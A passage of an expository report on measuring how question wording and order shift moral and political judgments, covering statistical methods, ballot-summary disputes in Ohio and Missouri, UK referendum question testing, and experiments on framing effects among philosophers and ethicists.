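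Repeating assemblies is expensive, and a few can reveal only a very large effect. If all three assemblies with one wording said yes and all three with the other said no, a standard exact test would give p = 0.10. With four of each, it would give p = 0.03, so the researcher would need eight assemblies to show an effect even if the wording determined every recommendation.

A cheaper option is to replace the assembly with many small groups that meet separately and each reach a decision, though an eight-person meeting does not refine judgments in the same way as an assembly with expert witnesses. Another is to randomise the wording of the final ballot among the members of a single assembly. This gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of how much those members still respond to wording after deliberating. With 50 members per wording, the margin of error on the gap between wordings is about 19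 percentage points either way, and the result applies only to that assembly.

### Percentage points and log-odds

A smaller gap does not always mean that people have become less sensitive to wording. Suppose approval under the two wordings is 60% and 40% before discussion, and 90% and 80% after it. The gap has halved from 20 points to 10, but this may be because discussion persuaded nearly everyone to approve, leaving few people undecided enough for the wording to change their answer.

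Log-odds offer a scale without this ceiling. The odds of approval are the share who approve divided by the share who do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The difference between the wordings is then

- for raw opinion, ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.41 − (−0.41) = 0.81
- after discussion, ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.8/0.2) = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81

In both conditions, the "survive" wording multiplies the odds of approval by 2.25. On the odds scale, then, discussion changed people's opinion of the hospital's action but not their sensitivity to the wording.

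Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, show that the two scales can give opposite answers. In their simulated example, a mentoring programme cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The effect is larger for on-site staff in percentage points but larger for remote staff in log-odds. Rohrer and Arslan recommend choosing the scale according to the decision being made. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. Data Colada argues that researchers should trust the log-odds when the observed outcome is a proxy for an underlying disposition.

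Both arguments apply to collective judgments. A hospital board that only wants to know whether its policy would depend on the wording should look at the percentages. If 90% approve under one wording and 80% under the other, the board can be reassured, since a majority approves either way. But it would be wrong to infer that discussion makes people resistant to framing, because discussion of another question might leave opinion evenly divided, and then the full 20-point gap could return.

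Log-odds are not the uniquely correct alternative either. Using data on police searches of cars, *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes* shows that assuming "no interaction" gives predictions from 9.2% to 14.2% for the same group of drivers, depending on the statistical model. Similarly, if approval after discussion is 90% under one wording, unchanged sensitivity implies approval under the other wording of 70% when sensitivity is measured in percentage points, 80% in log-odds, and 60% as the ratio of the two shares.

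It is therefore best to report both scales. They agree for the figures in the first table, where the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10 and from 0.81 to 0.44 in log-odds. Detecting the fall in log-odds takes about 990 people per cell, compared with 730 for the fall in percentage points. If the refined gap is zero, the choice of scale does not matter, because equal percentages are equal on every scale.

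### When the difference is not significant

Suppose a study with 730 people per cell estimates D at 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the interaction is not significant. This does not show that people are as sensitive to wording after discussion as before, because the interval includes reductions of more than half the 20-point gap. *Replication of "null results"* (2023) re-examined null findings from a replication project in cancer biology and found 11 studies that provided no evidence either for an effect or for its absence.

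Data Colada describes the opposite mistake, in which researchers infer an interaction because one effect is significant and another is not. With 100 people per cell, the raw gap of 20 points in the example would be significant and the refined gap of 10 points would not. The difference between the gaps is 10 points with a standard error of nearly 10, which is weak evidence that discussion changed the framing effect at all and does not support a claim that discussion eliminated it.

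To show that sensitivity is about the same, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the smallest difference that would matter, which *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* calls the smallest effect size of interest. For the hospital it might be 5 points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a D of −5 or lower and a D of +5 or higher. If both tests rule out these values at the 5% level, the researcher may call the two gaps equivalent. *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (2019) explains that this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the bounds. In the study that estimated D at 4 points, the 90% interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the result is inconclusive.

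Narrower equivalence bounds require larger samples. If approval were 62% and 42% both before and after discussion, the researcher would need nearly 3,300 people per cell for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points. Bounds of 10 points would need only about 820 per cell, but a researcher could then declare the two gaps equivalent even if discussion had removed almost half of the original 20 points, which is the kind of change the test is meant to rule out.

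The researcher also has to set the bounds before seeing the data, since any result will count as equivalent if the bounds are wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models as judges, takes its bounds from its own results, so it treats them only as limits on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence.

### Measures for other outputs

The framing gap suits yes-or-no questions with many respondents. Other kinds of output need other measures, and the researcher calculates each one for both the raw opinion and the refined output.

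| Measure | Formula | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate against the noise floor | F − F₀, where F is the share of cases whose verdict changes between two variants, and F₀ the share whose verdict changes when the same variant is repeated | The same person or model judges both variants |
| Majority reversals | R = (questions with a majority for under one wording and against under the other) / (all questions) | A vote settles the matter |
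| Normalised entropy | H = −(1/ln K) × Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers choosing option k out of K | Finding cases on which opinion is already divided |
| Maximum swing | S = highest share − lowest share across all variants | There are more than two variants |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's τ) | τ = (a − b) / [n(n−1)/2], where a pairs of items keep their order, b pairs swap, and n is the number of items | The output is a priority list |

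The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change between variants of a question. Some of these changes may not be due to wording, since a language model or a person may give a different verdict when asked the same question again. If 12% of verdicts change between variants and 8% change on repetition, the wording accounts for roughly 4 points. Both figures must be counted the same way. Suppose a model choosing between two verdicts departs from its usual one on 3% of runs. Comparing one new run with the usual verdict gives a noise floor (the rate of change on repetition) of 3%, but three runs fail to agree in about 9% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use three-run disagreement as their noise floor but compare each variant's single verdict with the usual one, so their floor is probably somewhat too high for that comparison.

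When there are several possible verdicts, some flips matter more than others. A change from "must override" to "must not override" reverses the hospital's instructions, while a change from "must" to "may" only relaxes them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly separate flips that change whether the narrator is to blame from those that do not.

In the first table, the majority reverses in raw opinion but not in refined opinion. The reversal also disappears when 60% and 40% become 90% and 80%, even though the log-odds difference stays the same. Chance can also produce reversals. If opinion is split exactly in half, two samples that saw the same wording will have opposite majorities about half the time, whatever their size. Researchers should therefore count how often majorities reverse between two random samples that saw the same wording.

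**Normalised entropy** is 0 when all the answers are the same and 1 when they are spread evenly over the options. It describes a single set of answers, so it can miss a framing effect completely. If 90% approve under one wording and 10% under the other, the entropy is 0.47 both times. It is more useful for predicting which cases are vulnerable to framing, because a small change in wording can more easily change the majority answer when the answers are evenly divided.

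**Maximum swing.** With two variants, the maximum swing is the size of the framing gap. Elkins and Chun call it the Negation Sensitivity Index and use it to compare several framings of one proposal. The swing grows with the number of variants even when wording has no effect, because extreme results are more likely to occur by chance among more variants. On an evenly divided question with 100 answers per variant, chance alone produces an average swing of about 6 points across two variants and 15 points across ten. A comparison of raw and refined judgments is fair only if both use the same number of variants and answers. Discussion groups usually supply fewer answers than surveys, which can make refined opinion look less steady than it is.

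Kendall's τ, a measure of rank correlation, is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a group ranks five hospital priorities as A, B, C, D, E under one wording and as B, A, C, E, D under another. Of the ten possible pairs, eight keep their order and two swap, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The formula gives every swap the same weight. But if the hospital has money for just one priority, only the swap of A and B changes what it funds, so the researcher should also report whether the funded items stayed the same.

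## The baseline: how far survey and ballot wording moves raw opinion

Before testing a refinement, a researcher needs to know how large the raw framing gap is, because refining opinion achieves little on a question whose wording hardly matters. The standard way to measure the gap is a split-ballot survey, which randomly assigns each respondent in one sample to one of two wordings and keeps the dates, answer options and earlier questions the same. The two halves are then alike on average in politics, religion and everything else, so any difference larger than sampling error comes from the wording.

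If 1,000 respondents are split equally between two wordings and opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the gap between the wordings is about 6 percentage points either way. Comparing separate polls with different wordings is a poor substitute for splitting one sample, since polling firms also differ in whom they reach, when they ask and how they weight the answers.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

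Donald Rugg's *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941) reported the best-known split-ballot result, which dates from 1940. One sample of Americans was asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample was asked whether it should allow them. Although forbidding the speeches and not allowing them amount to the same policy, 46% of the first sample would forbid them, while 62% of the second would not allow them.

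The gap is 16 points if people without an opinion stay in the total. Without them, the figures become 54% and 75%, and the gap grows to 21 points. Researchers should decide how to treat "don't know" answers before they see the data, and treat them the same way before and after refinement. Discussion usually leaves fewer people undecided, which could change the gap even if nobody with an opinion changed their mind.

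Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and described it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become much more tolerant of such speeches, but the asymmetry remained. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing* (1986), Hippler and Schwarz traced it largely to people with weak views. People who don't much care hear forbidding as active opposition and allowing as active support, so they say no to both. On this account, a refinement might close most of the gap just by getting such people to form a firm opinion.

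### Order effects in surveys

Schuman and Presser also asked two questions about abortion in different orders. The general question was whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to obtain a legal abortion. The specific question was about a pregnancy with a strong chance of a serious defect in the baby. When the general question came first, 61% said yes to it, but only 48% did when it came second. About 84% said yes to the specific question in either order.

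Respondents who have just approved of abortion for a serious defect may take the next question to be about women who have no such reason. Wanting no more children may also seem a weaker reason by comparison. If respondents read the question differently, they are in effect answering a different question, and a researcher could check for this by asking which cases they had in mind.

The Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 2003 with questions on same-sex relationships. Support for legal agreements giving gay and lesbian couples the rights of married couples was 37% when the question about agreements came first, and 45% when it followed a question about same-sex marriage. Answers about marriage did not change significantly with the order. People who had just opposed marriage could presumably support the agreements as a compromise.

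*Amendment 3 Falls to a Dead Heat* (SLU/YouGov Poll, 2026) reports a Saint Louis University poll in Missouri that randomised the order of two questions about new data centers. Opposition to a data center somewhere in the state was 66% when that question came first and 55% when it followed a question about one in the respondent's own community. This 11-point difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, so its size is uncertain. Opposition to a local data center was 68% when that question came first and 70% when it came second.

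| Question that moved | Asked first | Asked second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion for a married woman who wants no more children (support) | 61% | 48% | 13 points |
| Legal agreements for same-sex couples (support) | 37% | 45% | 8 points |
| A data center somewhere in Missouri (opposition) | 66% | 55% | 11 points |

In all three cases, as with the trolley cases, answers to only one of the two questions changed. But condemning the push makes people judge the turn more harshly, whereas opposing a local data center makes them less opposed to one elsewhere. So answering one question may not pull the next answer in the same direction.

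Question order can also distort a trend. In SLU/YouGov Poll's *Proposed Abortion Amendment Leads by 7 Points* (2026), published six months earlier, each respondent answered only one of the data center questions, and 44% opposed a data center in the state. The August release compares this with 55%, an increase of 11 points, but the 55% comes from people who had already answered the local question. The better comparison is with the 66% opposition among people who were asked the state question first, which gives an increase of 22 points. A before-and-after test of discussion could be distorted in the same way if the final questionnaire contained questions that the first one did not.

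### Political framing and competing frames

Emphasis frames can produce much larger gaps. When Sniderman and Theriault asked about a hate group's rally, 85% of respondents would allow it if the question began with free speech, and 45% if it began with the risk of violence. Chong and Druckman (2007) use these figures to introduce the subject in *Framing Theory*, but like the original disease problem, they are a poor guide to the typical size of a framing effect.

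*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing lost most of its influence when people met competing frames, as they generally do in a public debate. The medium-sized effects are similar to the published average for moral framing, before any correction for missing studies.

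The result for competing frames affects the choice of baseline. If survey respondents see one frame and discussion participants hear both, discussion may appear to reduce a gap that one extra sentence in the survey would have reduced as much. A third group that reads both considerations and answers immediately, without discussion, would show how much of the reduction comes from seeing both frames.

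Given the finding on behaviour, a change of wording that moves a survey result by 15 points may not move an election result by 15 points.

### Ohio's abortion measure of 2023

The wording of a moral question has its most direct consequences on a ballot, and the people who write ballots often want a particular result. In November 2023, Ohio voted on Issue 1, an amendment to the state constitution. Its text gave each person a right to make their own reproductive decisions, including those about contraception, fertility treatment, miscarriage care and abortion. The state could restrict abortion once the fetus was viable, unless the treating doctor judged the abortion necessary for the patient's life or health.

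The amendment's supporters wanted this text on the ballot, but the Republican-majority Ohio Ballot Board wrote a summary instead. According to Common Dreams' *Outrage as Ohio Court Lets GOP-Backed ‘Propaganda’ Stay on Ballot*, the summary said the amendment would "prohibit the citizens of the State of Ohio" from burdening, penalising or prohibiting abortion before "an unborn child" is viable.

The supporters sued. In September the Supreme Court of Ohio ordered the board to make clear that the amendment limited the state, but rejected every other objection (*Case Announcements*, 2023), so the phrase "unborn child" stayed.

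The court's distinction is close to the one between a false description and an emphasis frame. The board's first version misstated a fact, because the amendment restrains the government, not citizens. "Unborn child" and "fetus" refer to the same thing but suggest different views of its moral status, which is much of what the two sides were arguing about. There is no neutral word that both sides would accept, so a survey on the subject should probably use each term for half of its respondents.

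Two political scientists at Ohio Northern University tested the change before the vote with a survey experiment in *Northern Poll Topline Results* (Alexander and Curiel, 2023). Their statement, reprinted in Ada Icon's *ONU poll shows support for Issues 1 and 2*, was headed "Change in ballot language may have big effect on support for Issue 1". The poll covered 668 registered voters. If split in half, a sample of that size can measure the gap between the two groups only to within about 8 points either way. The official summary also differed from the amendment in several ways at once, so comparing the two texts cannot show whether "unborn child" in particular made the difference.

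There was some reason to expect a smaller effect in the voting booth, because 70% of respondents in the same poll had heard "quite a lot" about Issue 1 and another 24% had heard something. "If this were a more obscure issue, the language would matter vastly more," the political scientist David Niven said in Cleveland Scene's *Recent polling indicates Ohio abortion rights amendment has a good chance*. Voters approved the amendment with about 57% of the vote.

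### Missouri's Amendment 3 of 2026

Missouri voters approved a right to abortion in 2024. In 2025 the legislature proposed an amendment to repeal that right, allow abortion only in certain cases, and ban gender transition procedures for minors. The proposal's summary went through four versions, which the Missouri Court of Appeals sets out in full in *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025).

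| Version | Treatment of the 2024 amendment | Treatment of abortion | Treatment of minors' gender transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, May 2025 | Not mentioned | "Allow abortions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape, and incest" | "Protect children from gender transition" |
| First revision, September 2025 | "Amend Article I, section 36, approved in 2024", in fourth place | Same exceptions | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" |
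| Second revision, October 2025 | "Repeal" instead of "Amend", still in fourth place | Same exceptions | Unchanged |
| Appeals court, December 2025 | "Repeal the 2024 voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights", in first place | Exceptions, with a twelve-week limit for rape and incest | "Prohibit gender transition procedures for minors" |

Anna Fitz-James, a doctor who had submitted the petition behind the 2024 amendment, challenged the legislature's summary. A lower court agreed that it was unfair because it left out the fact that voters would be removing a right they had recently approved. Denny Hoskins, the secretary of state, then wrote the two revisions, and the lower court accepted the second.

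The appeals court objected to the ballot wording. It reasoned that few voters would know what "Article I, section 36" was. The promise to "allow" abortions in emergencies or after rape implied that the constitution did not yet permit them, but it already protected abortion up to viability, and the proposal would have narrowed access. The judges also objected to the word "guarantee" for miscarriage and other emergency care, since the existing amendment covered that care too. They put the repeal first because it was the proposal's main purpose. But they kept the word "repeal" when Fitz-James asked for "eliminate", which she thought ordinary voters would understand better.

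Most of these changes would fail the test for equivalent variants. A voter who wanted abortion to remain legal could read the legislature's version, conclude that a yes vote would permit some abortions, and vote for a measure that would prohibit most of them. If she opposed the measure after reading the court's version, she would be responding to a relevant fact. "Repeal" and "eliminate" would make a much better framing pair because both words describe the same legal effect.

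The same court had earlier reviewed the state's summaries of six drafts of the 2024 amendment. The summaries said the drafts would allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions". The judges rejected that description too, because every draft let the state regulate abortion to some degree.

Voters in Missouri rejected the new Amendment 3 on 3 November 2026. *Missouri voters reject Amendment 3* (Rainwater, 2026) gives the election-night count as 1,173,172 against and 941,065 in favour, or 55% to 45%.

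### What a single election can show

The polls make it hard to attribute this defeat to the court's rewriting. In February, when the court had already issued its summary, respondents who read the full ballot language backed the amendment by 47% to 40%, or 50% to 39% after the pollsters revised their weights. In August support was 43% and opposition 44%, and in November the measure lost by 11 points. The court's wording evidently did not turn a majority against the amendment in February, though support might have been higher with the legislature's wording.

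Much else changed during the year. EconoTimes' *Missouri Voters Defeat Measure Pairing Abortion Ban With Care Limits* (2026), citing NPR, reports that the committee against the amendment received over $26 million in large donations, compared with about $6.7 million for the campaign in favour. Merchant's *Three maps show how Missouri's support for abortion rights grew* (2026) reports that turnout also seemed stronger in Democratic areas. The 2024 amendment had passed with 51.6% of nearly 3 million votes, whereas only 2.1 million people voted on its repeal. The two results therefore come from rather different electorates as well as different questions.

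The measure also combined two moral questions in one vote. Its supporters campaigned mainly on the ban on transition procedures for minors (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*). Scott Fitzpatrick, the Republican state auditor, defended this emphasis by calling abortion "closer to a 50/50 issue" and transgender procedures "probably more like an 80/20 issue". In the February poll, views on gender-affirming care predicted support for the amendment better than views on abortion did. Someone who favoured abortion rights but opposed transition procedures for minors could not express both opinions with one vote. A researcher who wants a baseline on either question has to ask about each separately.

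An election gives one result under one wording, so like a single citizens' assembly it can't show the framing gap. But it does show how large a wording effect would have been needed to reverse the result. A different summary would have had to win over about 5.5% of those who voted in Missouri, or lose about 7% in Ohio. Framing gaps of that size are common in surveys, so wording could in principle decide such a vote, though it's unclear whether it would after a year of advertising.

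Election results can show how presentation affects votes when the law varies the ballot among voters. Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names from precinct to precinct. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, used this rotation to estimate that being listed first gained a candidate about 2.5 percentage points on average in the races where order mattered. No state is likely to give voters different descriptions of the same abortion amendment, so the evidence on ballot wording has to come from surveys.

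### Experiments on ballot language

In a survey experiment, Hastings and Cann (2014), *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, found that the title of a measure affects how people vote on it. Burnett and Kogan (2015), *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, varied both the description of ballot measures and whether respondents received the kind of information a campaign provides. The description affected votes when respondents had little other information, but its effect was much weaker when they had campaign information.

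This is essentially the four-cell design from the previous section, with campaign information as a small addition. It supports Niven's view that wording matters most on obscure measures. It also fits what Amsalem and Zoizner found for competing frames, since a campaign normally supplies arguments from both sides. But real campaigns are less tidy than experimental ones. In Missouri, many advertisements for the amendment did not mention abortion, and someone who had seen only those would have depended heavily on the ballot summary to learn what else she was voting on.

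The August 2026 poll in Missouri suggests how confusing official language can be on a less familiar subject. Proposition A asked voters whether to uphold a new congressional map that the legislature had adopted. In February the pollsters had described what the legislature did and asked whether people supported it. In August they used the ballot language instead, and 305 people answered both surveys.

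Of those who had supported the map, 48% now said they would vote yes, 19% said no and 33% were unsure. Of those who had opposed it, 53% said no, 20% said yes and 27% were unsure. The number of unsure respondents rose from 33 to 101. About a fifth of each side moved to the opposite answer, which looks more like confusion about the meaning of "yes" than persuasion. However, six months had passed and nobody had been randomly assigned to a wording, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

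Such movements largely cancel out, so a split-ballot survey could show only a small framing gap even if many people misread the question. Researchers can detect these misreadings by asking respondents, after they answer, what they think a yes vote would do.

### How the UK tests referendum questions

Before a referendum, the UK's independent Electoral Commission checks the proposed question for this kind of misunderstanding and assesses whether it is clear, simple and neutral. In interviews and focus groups, members of the public read the question, answer it and explain what they took it to mean. The Commission also consults likely campaigners on both sides and experts in plain language, then advises the government and legislature, which decide on the wording.

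The Scottish Government proposed the referendum question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In *Referendum on independence for Scotland* (2013), the Electoral Commission concluded that "Do you agree" could lead people towards answering yes, and recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" The Scottish Government accepted the change.

Later that year the Commission examined a question drafted for a possible vote on Europe, which asked whether the United Kingdom should "be a member" of the European Union. Some participants did not realise that the country was already a member, and could think the question was about joining. The Missouri judges found the same kind of fault in a summary that presented existing rights as new.

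By 2015 the government had replaced "be" with "remain" and kept yes and no as the answers. People could understand this version, but it mentioned only one of the two outcomes and gave "yes" to the side that wanted no change. In *Referendum on membership of the European Union* (2015), the Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question, with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union" as the answers. The government also accepted this.

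Interviews like these would suit a consultation on a moral question, perhaps better than they suit a referendum, because moral terms such as "respect", "harm" and "consent" are easier to misread than the name of an international organisation. In the hospital case, the Commission's approach would replace "Do you agree that the hospital should override the patient's refusal?" with something like "Should the hospital override the patient's refusal or respect it?", with each option written out. A consultation could also add "either is acceptable" as a third answer, which a referendum could hardly offer.

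Consulting both sides is also worth copying, but using a question should not require their agreement. On abortion, a side that expects to lose could object to every available term.

The procedure's main weakness for this purpose is that it does not measure a framing gap. A few dozen interviews can reveal that some people find "Do you agree" leading, but not whether it adds one point to the yes vote or ten. A consultation should therefore follow the interviews with a split-ballot survey of the two or three best wordings. Unlike a referendum, it can keep more than one wording in the final questionnaire, assign them at random and publish the result for each. If 58% favour overriding the refusal under one wording and 54% under another, the organisers can report a small majority with some confidence. If the figures are 58% and 44%, raw opinion does not settle the question, and a refinement would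 have something to improve.

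## Testing reflection and expertise

Organisers who find a large framing gap in raw opinion can ask people to think for longer, or consult people who have studied moral questions for years. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested both remedies on professional philosophers.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair contrasted drunk driving that harms nobody with drunk driving that kills someone. Another contrasted snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer one's own. Order affected the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. Kauppinen reports in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* that, in the trolley pair, 54% of philosophers rated turning the trolley and pushing a person as equally bad when they judged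 turning first, compared with 73% when they judged pushing first.

### The 2015 experiment

Those philosophers may have answered too quickly or not been specialists in such cases, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to give expertise a better chance of showing an effect. They emailed philosophy and other departments at American universities and recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Because both groups were highly educated, a difference between them would point to training in philosophy rather than education in general.

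Each participant rated two trolley cases in random order on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, in which someone diverts the trolley onto a side track. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a person in front of the trolley, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person onto the track. Participants then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in terms of people saved and the other in terms of deaths.

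A random half of the participants received a reflection prompt, which asked them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case". After each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before answering but could take longer. The median time spent on the first trolley case rose from 49 to 98 seconds, so most people took longer than the delay required.

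On the first disease-type problem, the shares choosing the gamble were as follows.

| Group | "Die" wording | "Saved" wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

If expertise is the refinement, D is 40 − 47 = −7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to 3, assuming that equal numbers saw each wording. Training in philosophy removed at most about 3 points of the gap, and may have removed none. This comparison is weaker than the four-cell test in one respect, because researchers can't randomly assign people to become philosophers.

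The reflection prompt, which was randomly assigned, also did not detectably reduce the gap. With roughly 345 people for each combination of wording and prompt, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 9 points either way. The study could have missed a modest reduction, but it would very probably have detected one that halved a 40-point gap.

The order of the cases also affected the ratings. Participants rated Push and Switch alike 24% of the time if Switch came first and 45% of the time if it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Participants who received the reflection prompt were less likely to rate the two cases alike (39% against 54%), so reflection did change people's opinions. But the order of the cases influenced them about as much as it did everyone else.

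Specialised knowledge made no detectable difference to order effects. Most of the philosophers (77%) already knew about trolley problems and the principle behind them, 40% said they had held a stable opinion, and 20% considered themselves experts. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Reversing the order of the two trolley cases changed the share who rated them alike from 26% to 56% among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. This makes a large advantage for ethicists unlikely, but it does not establish that they are more susceptible, because only 99 of them contributed to the comparison and it was one of many.

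Other research on experts makes the result less surprising. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts showed framing effects in the disease problem more often than college students did. They also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on short mathematical puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Evidently, people who are good at catching one kind of mistake can still be prone to another.

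### Why Switch moves more than Push

Order affected all three trolley cases, but by very different amounts.

| Case | Average badness when judged first | Average badness when judged second | Size of the order effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

When Switch came second, its rating moved about half of the way towards the rating Push received when it came first, while Push moved only about an eighth of the way towards Switch in the reverse order. A simple wish to be consistent would not produce this pattern, because it should pull the second answer towards the first in either order.

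Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that some reactions are stronger than others. People who have condemned the push find that judgment hard to take back, so they judge the turn more harshly to be consistent. People who have accepted the turn still find the push repellent, and they would rather treat the two cases differently than approve of the push.

Kauppinen thinks that attention explains the pattern better than a desire for consistency. Several moral reasons bear on both cases, including saving more people and not harming anyone against his will. People who judge the push first are reminded of the reason against harm, and they give it more weight when they then consider the man on the side track. Judging the turn first makes people more aware of the reason to save five, but not enough to overcome a strong objection to pushing.

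These explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is attention, people should do better when they look at several cases side by side. If people are adjusting their answers to be consistent, more reasoning might strengthen the order effect. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right. According to *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Kumar and Campbell cite three papers on order effects as evidence that people change their moral opinions through consistency reasoning. Kauppinen's explanation would fit those results equally well.

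Order affects legal decisions in the same one-sided way as survey answers. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, participants generally found an application in a scenario about MS acceptable when they considered it first, but unacceptable after deciding a scenario about depression. Their answers on depression hardly changed with the order. People designing a consultation should therefore be most careful about where they put questions on which respondents have only mild views.

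### Whether general principles move as well

An order effect on particular cases would matter less if experts could rely on principles that order did not affect. One candidate is the Doctrine of the Double Effect. In the version Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested, using one person's death as a means of saving others is morally worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing the man is worse than turning the trolley.

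In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who judged Switch first endorsed the principle, compared with 46% of those who judged Push first. The philosophers seemed to choose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

This finding did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Push or Drop first. The confidence interval for the difference excludes a shift as large as the original. But the conditions had changed. Half the participants had received the reflection prompt, half had read Drop instead of Push, and all had answered the disease-type problems in between. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of 2012, too few to show whether the original effect was real.

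Kauppinen takes the failure as a hopeful sign, because principles can correct verdicts about cases only if they do not merely follow from those verdicts. But another result of the 2015 study counts against this, because the case philosophers had read still influenced what they said about a general principle. Asked whether it is better or worse to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way, 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push.

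### Five biases in ethicists and laypeople

Two kinds of problem are a narrow basis for judging expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements*, Wiegmann and Horvath (2020) tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. They explain on Daily Nous that each participant read five scenarios, either all in versions expected to raise agreement with a moral claim or all in versions expected to lower it.

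In the table, "clear" means significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test, and "weak" means significant only on the more lenient one-sided test.

| Bias | What it involves | Effect on laypeople | Effect on ethicists | Smaller effect on ethicists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | The question mentions the five people saved or the one killed | Clear | None detected | Yes |
| Prospect | A choice like the disease problem, in terms of gains or losses | Clear | Clear | Yes |
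| Accounting | People assign costs to separate mental "accounts" | Weak | Weak | No significant difference |
| Perspective | The story is in the first or third person | None detected | None detected | No significant difference |
| Decoy | An extra option makes another look better | Weak | Weak | No significant difference |

Across all five scenarios, the wording significantly affected both groups. The effect was larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The ethicists' advantage is therefore slight, and it depends on two scenarios. Running five tests raises the chance of at least one false positive, and the usual correction lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.01. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Wiegmann acknowledged that the advantage on Prospect (p = 0.006) would remain significant after this correction but the advantage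 on Focus would not. He still expected the Focus result to replicate.

The ethicists' advantage on Prospect is hard to reconcile with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results on almost the same problem, where the gap between wordings was larger for philosophers than for other academics. One possible reason is that Wiegmann and Horvath compared ethicists with laypeople instead. If long education of any kind helps a little, only the comparison with laypeople would show it. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the difference came from sampling error, the materials or the participants. In both studies, the wording clearly influenced the experts.

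The null result for Perspective also contradicts a 2013 study by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, which found that telling a story in the first or third person affected philosophers and laypeople about equally, though in opposite directions. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, regards that finding as disconfirmed and is equally sceptical of a report that the smell of disinfectant changed philosophers' moral judgments. Some of the evidence against experts therefore concerned effects that probably do not exist.

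Even without that evidence, Horvath's review of the studies up to 2022 finds no clear advantage for philosophers. In one of those studies, Löhr (2019) asked philosophers and laypeople about a machine that could give someone a lifetime of pleasant but artificial experiences. Philosophers answered different versions of the question somewhat more consistently than laypeople, but 29% of them gave inconsistent answers.

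### Irrelevant options

Options that nobody picks can still influence people. Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer (2020), in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options*, tested this with a version of the push case. In the basic dilemma, people could only push one heavy person in front of a train or do nothing. A longer version added four options, such as dropping two people through a trapdoor.

Kauppinen reports that 32% of ethicists thought it acceptable to push when the basic two-option dilemma came first. When the six-option version came first, 49% accepted pushing in that version, and 55% then accepted it in the basic dilemma, 23 points more than when the basic dilemma came first. According to Horvath, this difference was highly significant among ethicists but not among laypeople. That contrast alone does not prove that ethicists are more susceptible. Overall, Wiegmann, Horvath and Meyer found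 ethicists no less susceptible than laypeople.

The likely reason is that dropping two people is plainly worse than pushing one, which makes pushing look moderate. People who cannot easily weigh all six options probably settle for the comparison they can make. Kauppinen says that he could work out what to do in the six-option case only by reasoning explicitly from simpler cases, and he thinks ethicists are right to distrust their immediate reactions to it. Expert panels in consultations often receive a list of policies. If the list includes an extreme version of one policy, the milder version may gain support that it would not have had if the extreme version had been left out.

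### The expertise defence

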